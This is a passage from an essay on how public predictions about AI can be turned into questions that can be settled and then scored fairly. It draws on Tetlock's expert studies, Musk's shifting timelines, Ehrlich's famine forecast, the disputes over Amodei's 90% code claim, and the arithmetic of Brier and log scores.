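Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that audiences don't demand certainty. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. They thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure", but they didn't mind being given a probability, such as a 57% chance of the Chicago Cubs winning, one of the baseball examples in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). When they had to choose between two advisers, most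 picked the one whose advice admitted uncertainty. They did dislike the word "probably" from advisers who otherwise seemed confident. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that putting a range around a numerical estimate tended to make people more willing to follow it.

These results are compatible with Price and Stone's, because both of their advisers gave probabilities and the students merely preferred the one whose probabilities were bolder. The setting may also matter, since baseball fans know that either team can win, while newspaper readers may have no idea how uncertain a forecast about AI is. And according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. A columnist who firmly said "80%" would probably lose few readers, so readers' tastes can't fully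 explain why so many columnists say "never".

### Whom journalists call

Editors and producers choose which experts the public hears. The best evidence on their choices comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He typically asked them how likely it was that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On the whole, their forecasts were little better than chance and less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

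The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock attributed this to how they thought. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, he distinguished hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many small ones. Foxes forecast better, but they often qualify their claims, while hedgehogs give reporters a clear story with a firm conclusion.

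Fame and overconfidence were correlated among Tetlock's experts, so fame may have made some of them overconfident instead of the other way around. Either way, the public hears more from the worse forecasters. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, so the famous ones had no audience to impress when they answered him. Their overconfidence was probably sincere, which makes it harder to correct than showmanship. Tetlock studied political experts, and nobody has repeated the study with commentators on AI.

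The evidence about AI is mostly anecdotal. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that technology reporters, unlike political reporters, pass on forecasts without looking up the speaker's earlier ones. His main example is an article in *The Information* that relayed Musk's predictions about humanoid robots without assessing them. Marcus is a rival pundit who picked his own examples, and one of them is weak. He mocks Sam Altman for saying that superintelligence now seems possible in the short term and that he hadn't thought so a year earlier, and contrasts this with Altman's boasts about GPT-5 in 2025. But Altman was openly saying that he had changed his mind, which is what critics usually want from forecasters.

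Marcus names a few exceptions, including Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who challenged Musk in an interview in August 2026. She disputed his premises several times, according to *Las predicciones de Elon Musk, el moderno «Casandra», para el futuro cercano* (Alvy, 2026). Musk criticized the media in response and said he was very good at predicting the future.

### What forecasters gain by shading their views

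Professional forecasters may have reasons to publish something other than their best guess. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) built two mathematical models of this, in which economic forecasters share public information but also have private evidence.

In one model, forecasters want to look well informed. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and one forecaster's own research gives an estimate of 4%. If she trusts the two figures equally, her honest forecast is 3%. Employers who believe she is honest can work back from her 3% to the 4%, and they will later judge her by how accurate the 4% was. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would like them to think her research gave that figure. She therefore publishes 2.5%, halfway between 2% and 3%.

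Employers soon come to expect that a forecaster will shade her forecast to look skilled, and they can then no longer tell from it what evidence she has. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts end up less precise than honest ones as a result, though they don't lean toward the consensus.

The other model is a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins, which gives forecasters a reason to stand out. In a much simpler case than theirs, growth has a 50% chance of coming in near 2% and a 5% chance of coming in near 4%. A hundred people have already forecast 2%, and nobody has forecast 4%. If the organizers draw lots to break ties, another person who forecasts 2% wins about one time in 200. Someone who forecasts 4% wins one time in 20, even though that forecast is one-tenth as likely to be right.

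Published forecasts look more like the contest. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which unusually high forecasts tended to turn out too high and unusually low ones too low, as they would if people exaggerated their differences. *Biased surveys*, a 2023 slide deck, estimates that forecasters' honest beliefs were 30% to 100% less spread out than their published forecasts, though the estimate depends on its own model of their motives. Sincere overconfidence could produce much the same pattern, so the data alone can't prove that forecasters exaggerate strategically. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation model in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. They found that people's honesty varied partly as the theory predicts, but they also saw behavior that the standard theory doesn't predict.

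Public commentary on AI resembles a contest in which losing does almost no harm. A writer who alone correctly predicts a crash or a breakthrough can benefit from it for years. But the comparison is limited, because in both models someone checks the forecasts against the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen also leave out forecasters who profit when people act on what they say. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes that motive in a later model. It may well matter more than a reputation for accuracy to the head of a company that is raising money.

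### Why "never" doesn't run out

A critic who says that AI will never write a great novel sets no deadline for the prediction. Each year without such a novel is weak evidence for the claim, even though it feels like another success and lets the critic claim a longer record of being right. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that AI will never do it and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next 50 years. After ten years without a great novel by an AI, the reader should raise the probability of "never" to only about 56%, because ten such years were also quite likely if the task was hard but possible.

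If a machine does a task that a critic said it couldn't, the critic can still say that the task wasn't a real test. Sometimes that is reasonable. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess like a champion, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. A critic who predicted that machines would fail at chess can fairly conclude that it was a poor test of intelligence, as long as they also count that forecast as wrong.

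Few of Tetlock's experts admitted to a plain error when he asked about their failed forecasts, the subject of his 1998 paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". Some said events had nearly gone their way, and others said they were right but early, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Any of these explanations can be true, but experts whose forecasts had come true were much less inclined to say they had nearly been wrong.

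Critics can write their tests down early to avoid the suspicion that they moved the target later. Marcus did so at the end of 2024 with ten challenges for AI, so nobody can say that he invented them after AI's mathematical results in the summer of 2026. The weak point is that Marcus also does the grading. In his September 2026 post, he says that AI has met roughly none of the challenges.

### Elon Musk's moving deadline

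Claims about when AI will reach a given level usually survive being wrong because the forecaster sets a new date. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Fortune (2024) pointed out at the time that his forecasts are often too early, especially for products he is selling. He had said for years that self-driving Teslas were close and had once planned to fly to Mars by 2024. The table combines the forecasts that Marcus quotes with others from *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

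| When Musk spoke | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | Possibly the end of 2026 |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

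Musk's timeline shrank between 2017 and 2024, but his predicted date has since moved from 2025 to 2027 or 2028, so Mehta's description of a timeline that keeps shrinking no longer fits. In April 2024 the predicted event was about 20 months away, and in August 2026 it was still 16 months away. Marcus says that Musk "quietly" pushed back the date. Marcus offered both times to bet Musk a million dollars and says he got no reply.

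Marcus also says that Musk changed only the date, which is slightly unfair. The August claim leaves out physical work and requires superhuman ability at everything digital, a higher standard than being smarter than one person. The 2024 claim was also hedged with "my guess" and "probably". Musk has repeatedly predicted dates that were too early, but that doesn't prove the latest one wrong. AI has improved enormously since April 2024, and a listener who took Musk to be right about the direction and a few years early would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who dismissed him. But when he gave the new date, he didn't publicly explain why the old one had failed, so his listeners can't tell whether he has learned anything about timing.

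### Paul Ehrlich's famine

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich's reputation long outlasted his failed prediction. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever emergency programs anyone began. Reason reprints the passage in a hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). The mass starvation never came, as Demsas (2026) points out in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. The book sold 3 million copies, and on January 31, 1980, a month after the decade ended, Ehrlich was a guest on *The Tonight Show*, according to *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*.

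Paul Ehrlich never gave up the argument. In Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009), *The Population Bomb Revisited*, he and his wife Anne, the original book's uncredited co-author, called its basic message "even more important today". The Adam Smith Institute's *The population bomb four decades on*, a critical post by a free-market think tank, quotes them as saying that perhaps the book's worst flaw was being "much too optimistic about the future". They pointed to collapsing fisheries, vanishing species and global warming. Those problems are real, but the book had predicted famine by a deadline.

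Ehrlich's better defense was that a warning can succeed by preventing what it predicts. Population Connection, a group that campaigns on population growth, reports that he meant his warnings to avert disaster, and that he blamed his error about food on the Green Revolution, a rise in crop yields that he said nobody could have foreseen. The defense that a warning can prevent disaster would excuse someone who had written "unless we act", but Ehrlich had written that it was too late to act.

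Paul Ehrlich's scientific standing also protected him. He won many prestigious awards, according to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), and had done respected work on butterflies. When critics attacked him after a *60 Minutes* interview, he replied that his work was peer-reviewed and wrote, "If I'm always wrong so is science," according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*. By then he had lost a well-known bet on resource prices to the economist Julian Simon. Demsas notes that when a leading scientific journal published a tribute in November 2026, it gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

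His supporters helped his forecast survive by dropping the date. In a 2009 notice headed *The Vindication of a Public Scholar*, the Society of Environmental Journalists wrote that his predictions of catastrophe "have not come true. Yet." Adding "Yet" removed the deadline from a forecast about the 1970s, so it can never be proved wrong.

### When a flat claim is worth making

Demsas thinks Ehrlich was badly wrong but still admires how plainly he wrote. She credits him with being remarkably specific, unlike writers who qualify every statement in case it turns out false. The philosopher Karl Popper took this point further, holding that a scientific theory should rule things out, and that the more it rules out, the more ways there are to test it. "AI will never do this" has the same form as "No machine can run forever without a source of energy," which is excellent science even though it has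 no date and nobody can finally confirm it.

Popper's argument supports a claim about limits only if the person making it says what would refute it and then accepts the refutation. Physicists can describe the machine that would prove them wrong. Dreyfus couldn't, or at least didn't, say what level of computer chess would prove him wrong. Ehrlich named a decade and a death toll, but didn't accept the refutation.

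Some categorical claims are arguments about how a kind of system works. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This limit claim applies to all computers and needs no date or probability. But the proof leaves open whether software can check most of the programs people actually write, so speakers who conclude from it that software can't are making a forecast. So is a critic who explains why language models make things up and then predicts, as Zitron did, that they will keep doing so just as often.

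Defenders of bold claims are also right that caution can be a way to avoid blame. "AI could transform medicine within a decade" is compatible with any outcome. In the theft case from the courtroom experiments, a hesitant prosecution witness who had made a mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident one who hadn't, which suggests why a calculating speaker would hedge. A flat "by 2030" takes more courage than "could", and is far more useful for judging whether the speaker understands the subject.

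The defense of bold conjectures is weakest when governments act on them, because people living under a policy may lose far more than scientists do when a conjecture fails its test. In 1976 and 1977, India sterilized more than 8 million people and sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. Demsas doesn't show that Ehrlich caused this, but Ehrlich had advocated coercive sterilization in India, citing a famine he called unavoidable.

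A speaker can be bold without saying "never". "There is a 95% chance that no AI will win a Pulitzer Prize for fiction before 2032" is nearly as strong, and Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that the number would put few people off. Anyone can also look up the outcome in 2032.

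## Turning a claim into a question that can be settled

Few people who make claims about AI attach a probability and a date, so someone else usually has to turn the claim into a question that can be settled. That person should quote the claim, work out what kind of claim it is, ask the speaker what would count against it, define its terms, list the awkward cases, and only then attach a probability. A mistake at any stage can produce a question that is easy to settle but doesn't match what the speaker said.

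A fair question for testing a claim is one that the person who made it and a critic would both have accepted at the time, before either knew the answer. Suppose a columnist wrote in January 2025 that "AI will never prove a major open theorem". AI has since settled famous problems, so the columnist looks wrong on almost any reading, but the question should still be one that both sides would have accepted in January 2025.

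### Quoting the claim and asking about it

The quotation should include the date and the sentences around the claim, because paraphrases tend to lose the speaker's qualifications. On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript, 2025).

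People often leave out the "may" when they repeat the twelve-month forecast, according to *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Others took the 90% forecast to be about jobs. Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought it had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

The columnist's sentence could mean several things. It might mean that a machine that prints out a proof hasn't proved anything, because proving takes understanding. No result could test that claim. It might mean that the models of January 2025 couldn't produce a proof that mathematicians would accept, which someone could have checked that week. Or it might be a forecast that no machine will ever produce one, which is the only one of these claims that needs a deadline.

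The quickest way to find out what a claim means is to ask the speaker. Speakers know best what they meant, and once they have answered, they can't easily disown the question later. The answer should come before the deadline, because speakers who know how things turned out have a reason to choose a lenient reading. Seven months after his forecast, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

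If the speaker doesn't reply, the questioner can write a strict version of the question and a lenient one, and grade both. That takes more work, but it shows readers how much the verdict depends on the interpretation.

### Fixing the terms

Settlement criteria must specify a task, a threshold for success, a deadline, a source of evidence and a judge. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, are good examples. One is that AI will play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Cotra rules out special training for the game and limits how much the surrounding software may help. The deadline is 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on December 31, and in doubtful cases the AI may spend about what a person would charge for the task. The judge is the weakest part, because Cotra will rely on friends who understand current AI where a direct test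 is impractical. That is fine for a personal forecast, but a stranger who had bet on the answer would probably object.

Cotra also had to choose between measuring the right thing and measuring something that pollsters track. To forecast how much Americans care about AI, Cotra used the share who tell Gallup that advancing technology is the country's most important issue, which was 1% in December 2025. Cotra calls this measure awkward and would have preferred AI's typical rank among issues, but knew of no regular poll on that. An imperfect measure is usually the better choice if it is the only one that will be published. Cotra defines AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%. This definition has the opposite problem, because it is precise but no company will run the experiment.

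The hardest word to define in the columnist's sentence is "major". A panel of mathematicians could decide case by case, which comes closest to the ordinary meaning, but panelists might think less of a problem once a machine had solved it. A minimum age for the problem, such as 25 years, is easy to check but admits old problems that nobody much cared about. A published list avoids both difficulties, though it will leave out some famous problems. The seven Millennium Prize Problems would make a very demanding list. The mathematician Steve Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century is broader, and the columnist could hardly object that it is too easy.

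The question can become pointless if its rules on human help are too strict or too loose. If people may do nothing, no result will count, because somebody has to give the machine the problem. But if any help is allowed, a mathematician who used a chatbot to tidy up a proof would refute the columnist. A workable rule lets people state the problem, supply software and published papers, and check the result, but not contribute mathematical ideas. Cotra gives about an 80% chance that AI still won't be able, by the end of 2026, to write "from scratch" a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Cotra doesn't say whether a model given a famous problem is starting from scratch.

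A computer-checked proof should be enough to establish that the reasoning is correct. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language, more reliably than a human referee can. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the famous conjecture and not an easier one that resembles it. The finished question might read:

> By December 31, 2027, will an AI system prove or disprove a conjecture on Smale's list that was open on January 1, 2025, using no human mathematical ideas beyond those in the published literature? A computer-checked proof counts once two mathematicians with no ties to the developer confirm that it addresses the right statement. Any other proof counts once three specialists with no ties to the developer have verified it. A mathematician whom both sides accept will decide disputes.

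A proof doesn't count if it covers only a special case or if someone had already published it. The second rule would have kept Ashby from praising a program for rediscovering a proof by Pappus. If the developer won't release a record of how the system found the proof, the judge may accept a signed account from the people involved. If anyone later finds a fatal error, the verdict is reversed. The rules exclude Smale's last problem, on the limits of human and artificial intelligence, because it is too broad for any proof to settle.

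These choices can determine the answer. The Jacobian conjecture is on Smale's list, so the AI result of July 2026 makes the answer yes, provided that nobody gave the model the key idea. It isn't a Millennium problem, so a question limited to those would depend on the Navier–Stokes result of that September. The institute that awards the Millennium prizes waits at least two years after publication. If the question had used the same rule, its deadline would have passed before the wait ended, and the columnist would have won only because of the wait.

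### From words to numbers

In March 1951, a CIA office described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took that to mean about a 65% chance. When he asked members of its board, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018). Kent later argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for using a few expressions consistently. In the resulting table, which Econlib (2015) reprints, "almost certain" means 93%, give or take about six points, and "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take about five.

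Readers don't share any such table of what probability terms mean. A later CIA survey, described in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review covering 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on such terms, puts the average for "very likely" at 84% and for "rare" at 10%, with wide variation within and between studies. Interpretation of "possible" varies especially widely, with some people putting it near zero and others near 50%, according to the literature summarized in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

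The same person usually means much the same thing by "likely" each time, but one person may mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, as *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains. Statistical training doesn't seem to help much, since *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found large variation among both statisticians and non-statisticians. It also found that one person's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" usually didn't add up to 100%. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people often use "unlikely" for things that never happen. A pundit who calls an AI achievement "unlikely" may therefore mean that it has a 20% chance or that it won't happen.

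Official definitions don't fully standardize how people interpret probability words. American intelligence guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, but Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that people often ignore such guidelines. Language models don't translate these words into numbers neutrally either, because how likely a model rates a statement distorts its translation.

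This is a good reason not to assign numbers to a speaker who didn't give any. A grader who reads "likely" as 90% can make a sensible person look reckless, while a friendlier grader can read it as 55%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* also notes that people's intuitive numbers are often overconfident or inconsistent with each other. An inferred figure may therefore suggest more precision than the speaker's thinking had.

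But a grader who refuses to infer anything can't score vague speakers. It is best to ask the speaker for a number and, if none is given, to publish a range with the reasoning behind it, label it as inferred, and invite the speaker to correct it. Redwood Research did something similar with Amodei's forecast. It took "three to six months" to mean a 50% chance by about four and a half months, and from that inferred a probability of around 65% by six months, though someone else might reasonably have said 80%.

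When a chance is small, the number people give can depend on the format in which they are asked for it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites an earlier survey by the Institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the Institute asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. A questioner should therefore show the speaker the answer in both forms.

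### Converting "never"

Read literally, "never" is a probability of zero, which few people would defend if pressed. Suppose the columnist, when asked, is 99% sure that AI won't prove a major open theorem within 20 years. This conversion is generous, because the claim is milder than "never". To get a forecast for a shorter period, assume that the chance of a proof is the same every year, *p*. The chance of 20 years without a proof is then (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.99 gives a *p* of about 0.0005, or 0.05% a year. The chance of a proof within three years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is about 0.15%, or one in 660. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

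| Confidence that it won't happen in 20 years | Chance each year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.015% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 5.2% |

The chance of a proof may not be constant from year to year. If AI keeps improving, a proof is more likely in year 20 than in year one, so the three-year figure should be lower. If the current boom is the only real chance, the figure should be higher. But it can't exceed the 1% chance for the full 20 years, because anything that happens within three years also happens within 20. If the columnist finds even 1% absurdly low for the next three years, then 99% confidence about the next 20 was too high.

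### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei's forecast had a number and a deadline, but people still disagree about how to grade it, mainly because he didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests code at Anthropic. But he was answering a question about jobs across the economy, so "the code" would naturally mean everyone's.

The Information took the forecast to mean all code and, after six months, asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, about it. Claude's answer began "Grade: F". Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online registry, also marks the forecast as missed.

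Redwood Research chose what it considered the charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic alone. Its post, which drew partly on private conversations with employees, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share would be closer to 90% if it included every useful script, even those that people ran once and threw away. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* doubted that this reading was charitable, since AI might write more of the code at companies doing routine work. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more forgiving, concluding that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile", although the blog had saved the quotation expecting it to look laughable.

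The forecast missed its deadline on both readings of whose code he meant, and it comes close to being right only if throwaway scripts are counted. Later figures show that AI's share was growing fast, but they differ widely. In January 2026, an Anthropic engineer put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson said 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). A study in *Science*, cited in the same article, examined American Python functions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that AI had written about 29% of them.

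Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders say 90% or more because they include scripts and experimental code, according to a footnote, which also describes the 80% figure as conservative because the count misses some of Claude's work. Google's share was 75% in April. In one survey, users of AI tools put their own 2025 average at 42%, which included code AI had only helped with. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) rightly warns against averaging such numbers. GitHub counts proposed changes instead. AI agents started more than 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

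One follow-up question in March 2025 could have prevented most of this argument: "Will AI write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges in August 2025, by the company's own count?" That question has a clear scope, a measure and a source for the answer. Settling a second question, about all professional software, would have required a survey that nobody was running.

### A percentage that wasn't a probability

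Professional forecasters make wording mistakes too. In its first survey, LEAP, a panel of experts who forecast AI progress, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The survey then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

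A share of votes isn't a probability. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote share for "rapid" is 0.10 × 80% plus 0.90 × 15%, or about 22%, more than double the chance she gives to rapid progress.

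Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended calling the results probabilities. Less than two weeks after Bouchard objected, the Institute had changed both the report and its public summary to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". In defense of the question itself, Murphy reasonably argued that no instrument measures "the general level of AI progress", and that asking about the panel's later verdict gives the organizers something they can score.

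Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Murphy replied that respondents could also choose it if they expected slower progress, and that some thought AI had already reached it. But each scenario bundles many predictions. In the slow one, household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from humans. The prediction about breakthroughs is already out of date in mathematics. A panelist in 2030 may have to decide which of these predictions matters more.

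### Benchmarks that change

Even benchmarks, which look like the safest source of settlement criteria because they produce a number, can be hard to use. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found that many of the numbers can't be used together. A forecaster who wanted to predict how long a task AI can do from the computing power used to train it would have had both figures for only seven of the systems. Companies had mostly stopped disclosing computing power for their closed models, and METR's time horizons covered none of the open ones.

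Tests also change while keeping their names. Seven systems had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon test. If the new version had changed every result by the same proportion, a system with twice another's horizon on the old version would also have had twice its horizon on the new one. Costa estimates that it had about 2.3 times the other's horizon, though with so few systems the true figure could be barely above two. A trend line that joins the two versions may therefore show progress that comes partly from the change of test.

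Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in the record came from METR. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 could be wrong in the same direction. These figures describe only a selected sample of the field, and they cast more doubt on long extrapolations than on the answer to a yes-or-no question about one named test.

Even a question that names a test can be hard to settle if models exceed what the test can measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. METR estimated that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. The model's 80% time horizon was only about three hours. A question about time horizons therefore needs to state the success rate, the version of the test, and how the question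 will be settled if METR can report only a lower bound.

### Claims that resist every wording

Some claims remain untestable even after all this work. "AI will never really be creative" is one, because the speaker can always deny that a given poem or proof was really creative. The claim can be broken into tasks that the speaker thinks require creativity, as Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did when they drew up a list of tasks for a bet. No list will capture everything the speaker meant. But if AI does every task on it and the speaker's view doesn't change, then the view wasn't a prediction about those tasks, and readers have no reason to use it to guess what AI will do next.

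Another option is a vote by a panel that the speaker helps choose. This suits claims about quality better than claims about mechanism. It is expensive, and the result depends on who votes, but there may be no better test for something like "a great novel".

The worst option is to replace the claim with a similar one that is easier to grade. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions and AI Forecast Ledger both did this with Hinton's forecast about how well machines would read scans. Under AI Forecast Ledger's written rule, the forecast is correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and its evidence is that the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Two language models checked and agreed with its verdict.

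If none of these options works, a record can still list the claim as ungraded, with the date someone asked for a test and any reply from the speaker. The claim shouldn't count as a miss, and the speaker shouldn't be able to cite it later as a prediction that came true.

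## Scoring the answers

Once the outcome is known, someone still has to judge how well each forecaster did. The simplest method is to count correct predictions, as the State of AI Report does with its yearly predictions. But this method treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as equally right if the event happens and equally wrong if it doesn't, so forecasters can exaggerate their confidence without lowering their scores. Statisticians have better methods, many developed for weather forecasts, and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

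### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some papers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.

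The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was the first to state the general condition clearly, in 1956.

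The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The score will be (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Any report other than the honest one therefore makes the expected score worse. The second term is the penalty that even an honest forecaster should expect, because the event is uncertain.

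Squaring the gap is essential. If the score were the unsquared gap, known as the absolute error, the forecaster's expected score would be *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which equals *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*. This is a straight line in *q*, so the best report is 0 if the forecaster thinks the event less likely than not, and 1 if more likely. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of showing a six. Someone who says 17% should expect an average error of 0.28, but someone who says 5% should expect only 0.20, and someone who says "never" only 0.17. Grading commentators by absolute error would therefore encourage them to present uncertain predictions as certain.

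### Forecasts near certainty

The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, or log score. Here it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. Lower is again better. The table shows both scores for an event that happened. The 8.6% and 2.3% are the chances that experts and superforecasters, respectively, gave in 2022 to AI's gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad.

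| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The superforecasters did only slightly worse than the experts on the Brier score, and a forecaster who had given the result no chance would have done only slightly worse than the superforecasters. The gaps are much larger on the log score. The experts did 1.32 nats better than the superforecasters because they had thought the result 3.7 times as likely. A forecaster who had given it no chance would have received an infinite penalty, which no number of correct forecasts could offset.

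A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves their log score by only 0.009 if the event happens, but worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus explains in an essay on its scoring system that it uses log scores because many of the events it cares about are unlikely but important. It also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that nobody's score can be infinitely bad.

The Brier score can favor forecasts that a rare event won't happen. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. If an earthquake has a 0.1% chance, a forecast of 0% beats one of 0.3%, even though 0.3% would be a far more useful warning. The log score treats errors on the two sides of the truth differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic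 Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that it favors forecasts that err toward caution. If the true chance is 90%, forecasts of 85% and 95% are equally bad on the Brier score, but on the log score the expected penalty for the error is almost twice as large at 95%.

The two rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose that 2% of a long list of AI milestones arrive on time, and that one forecaster gave each one a 0.1% chance and another gave each one 5%. The first will have the better Brier score and the second the better log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so graders should choose the rule before they know the outcomes. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an alarm system, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

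### What number is "never"?

A columnist who says AI will "never" do something has given no probability, so a grader has to supply one. The literal reading is 0%. A reading of 1% allows for some exaggeration, and 5% treats "never" as a forceful way of saying "very unlikely". The table shows the average scores for ten such claims, each with a deadline, if one turns out wrong and if three do.

| Reading of "never" | Brier, one fails | Brier, three fail | Log, one fails | Log, three fail |
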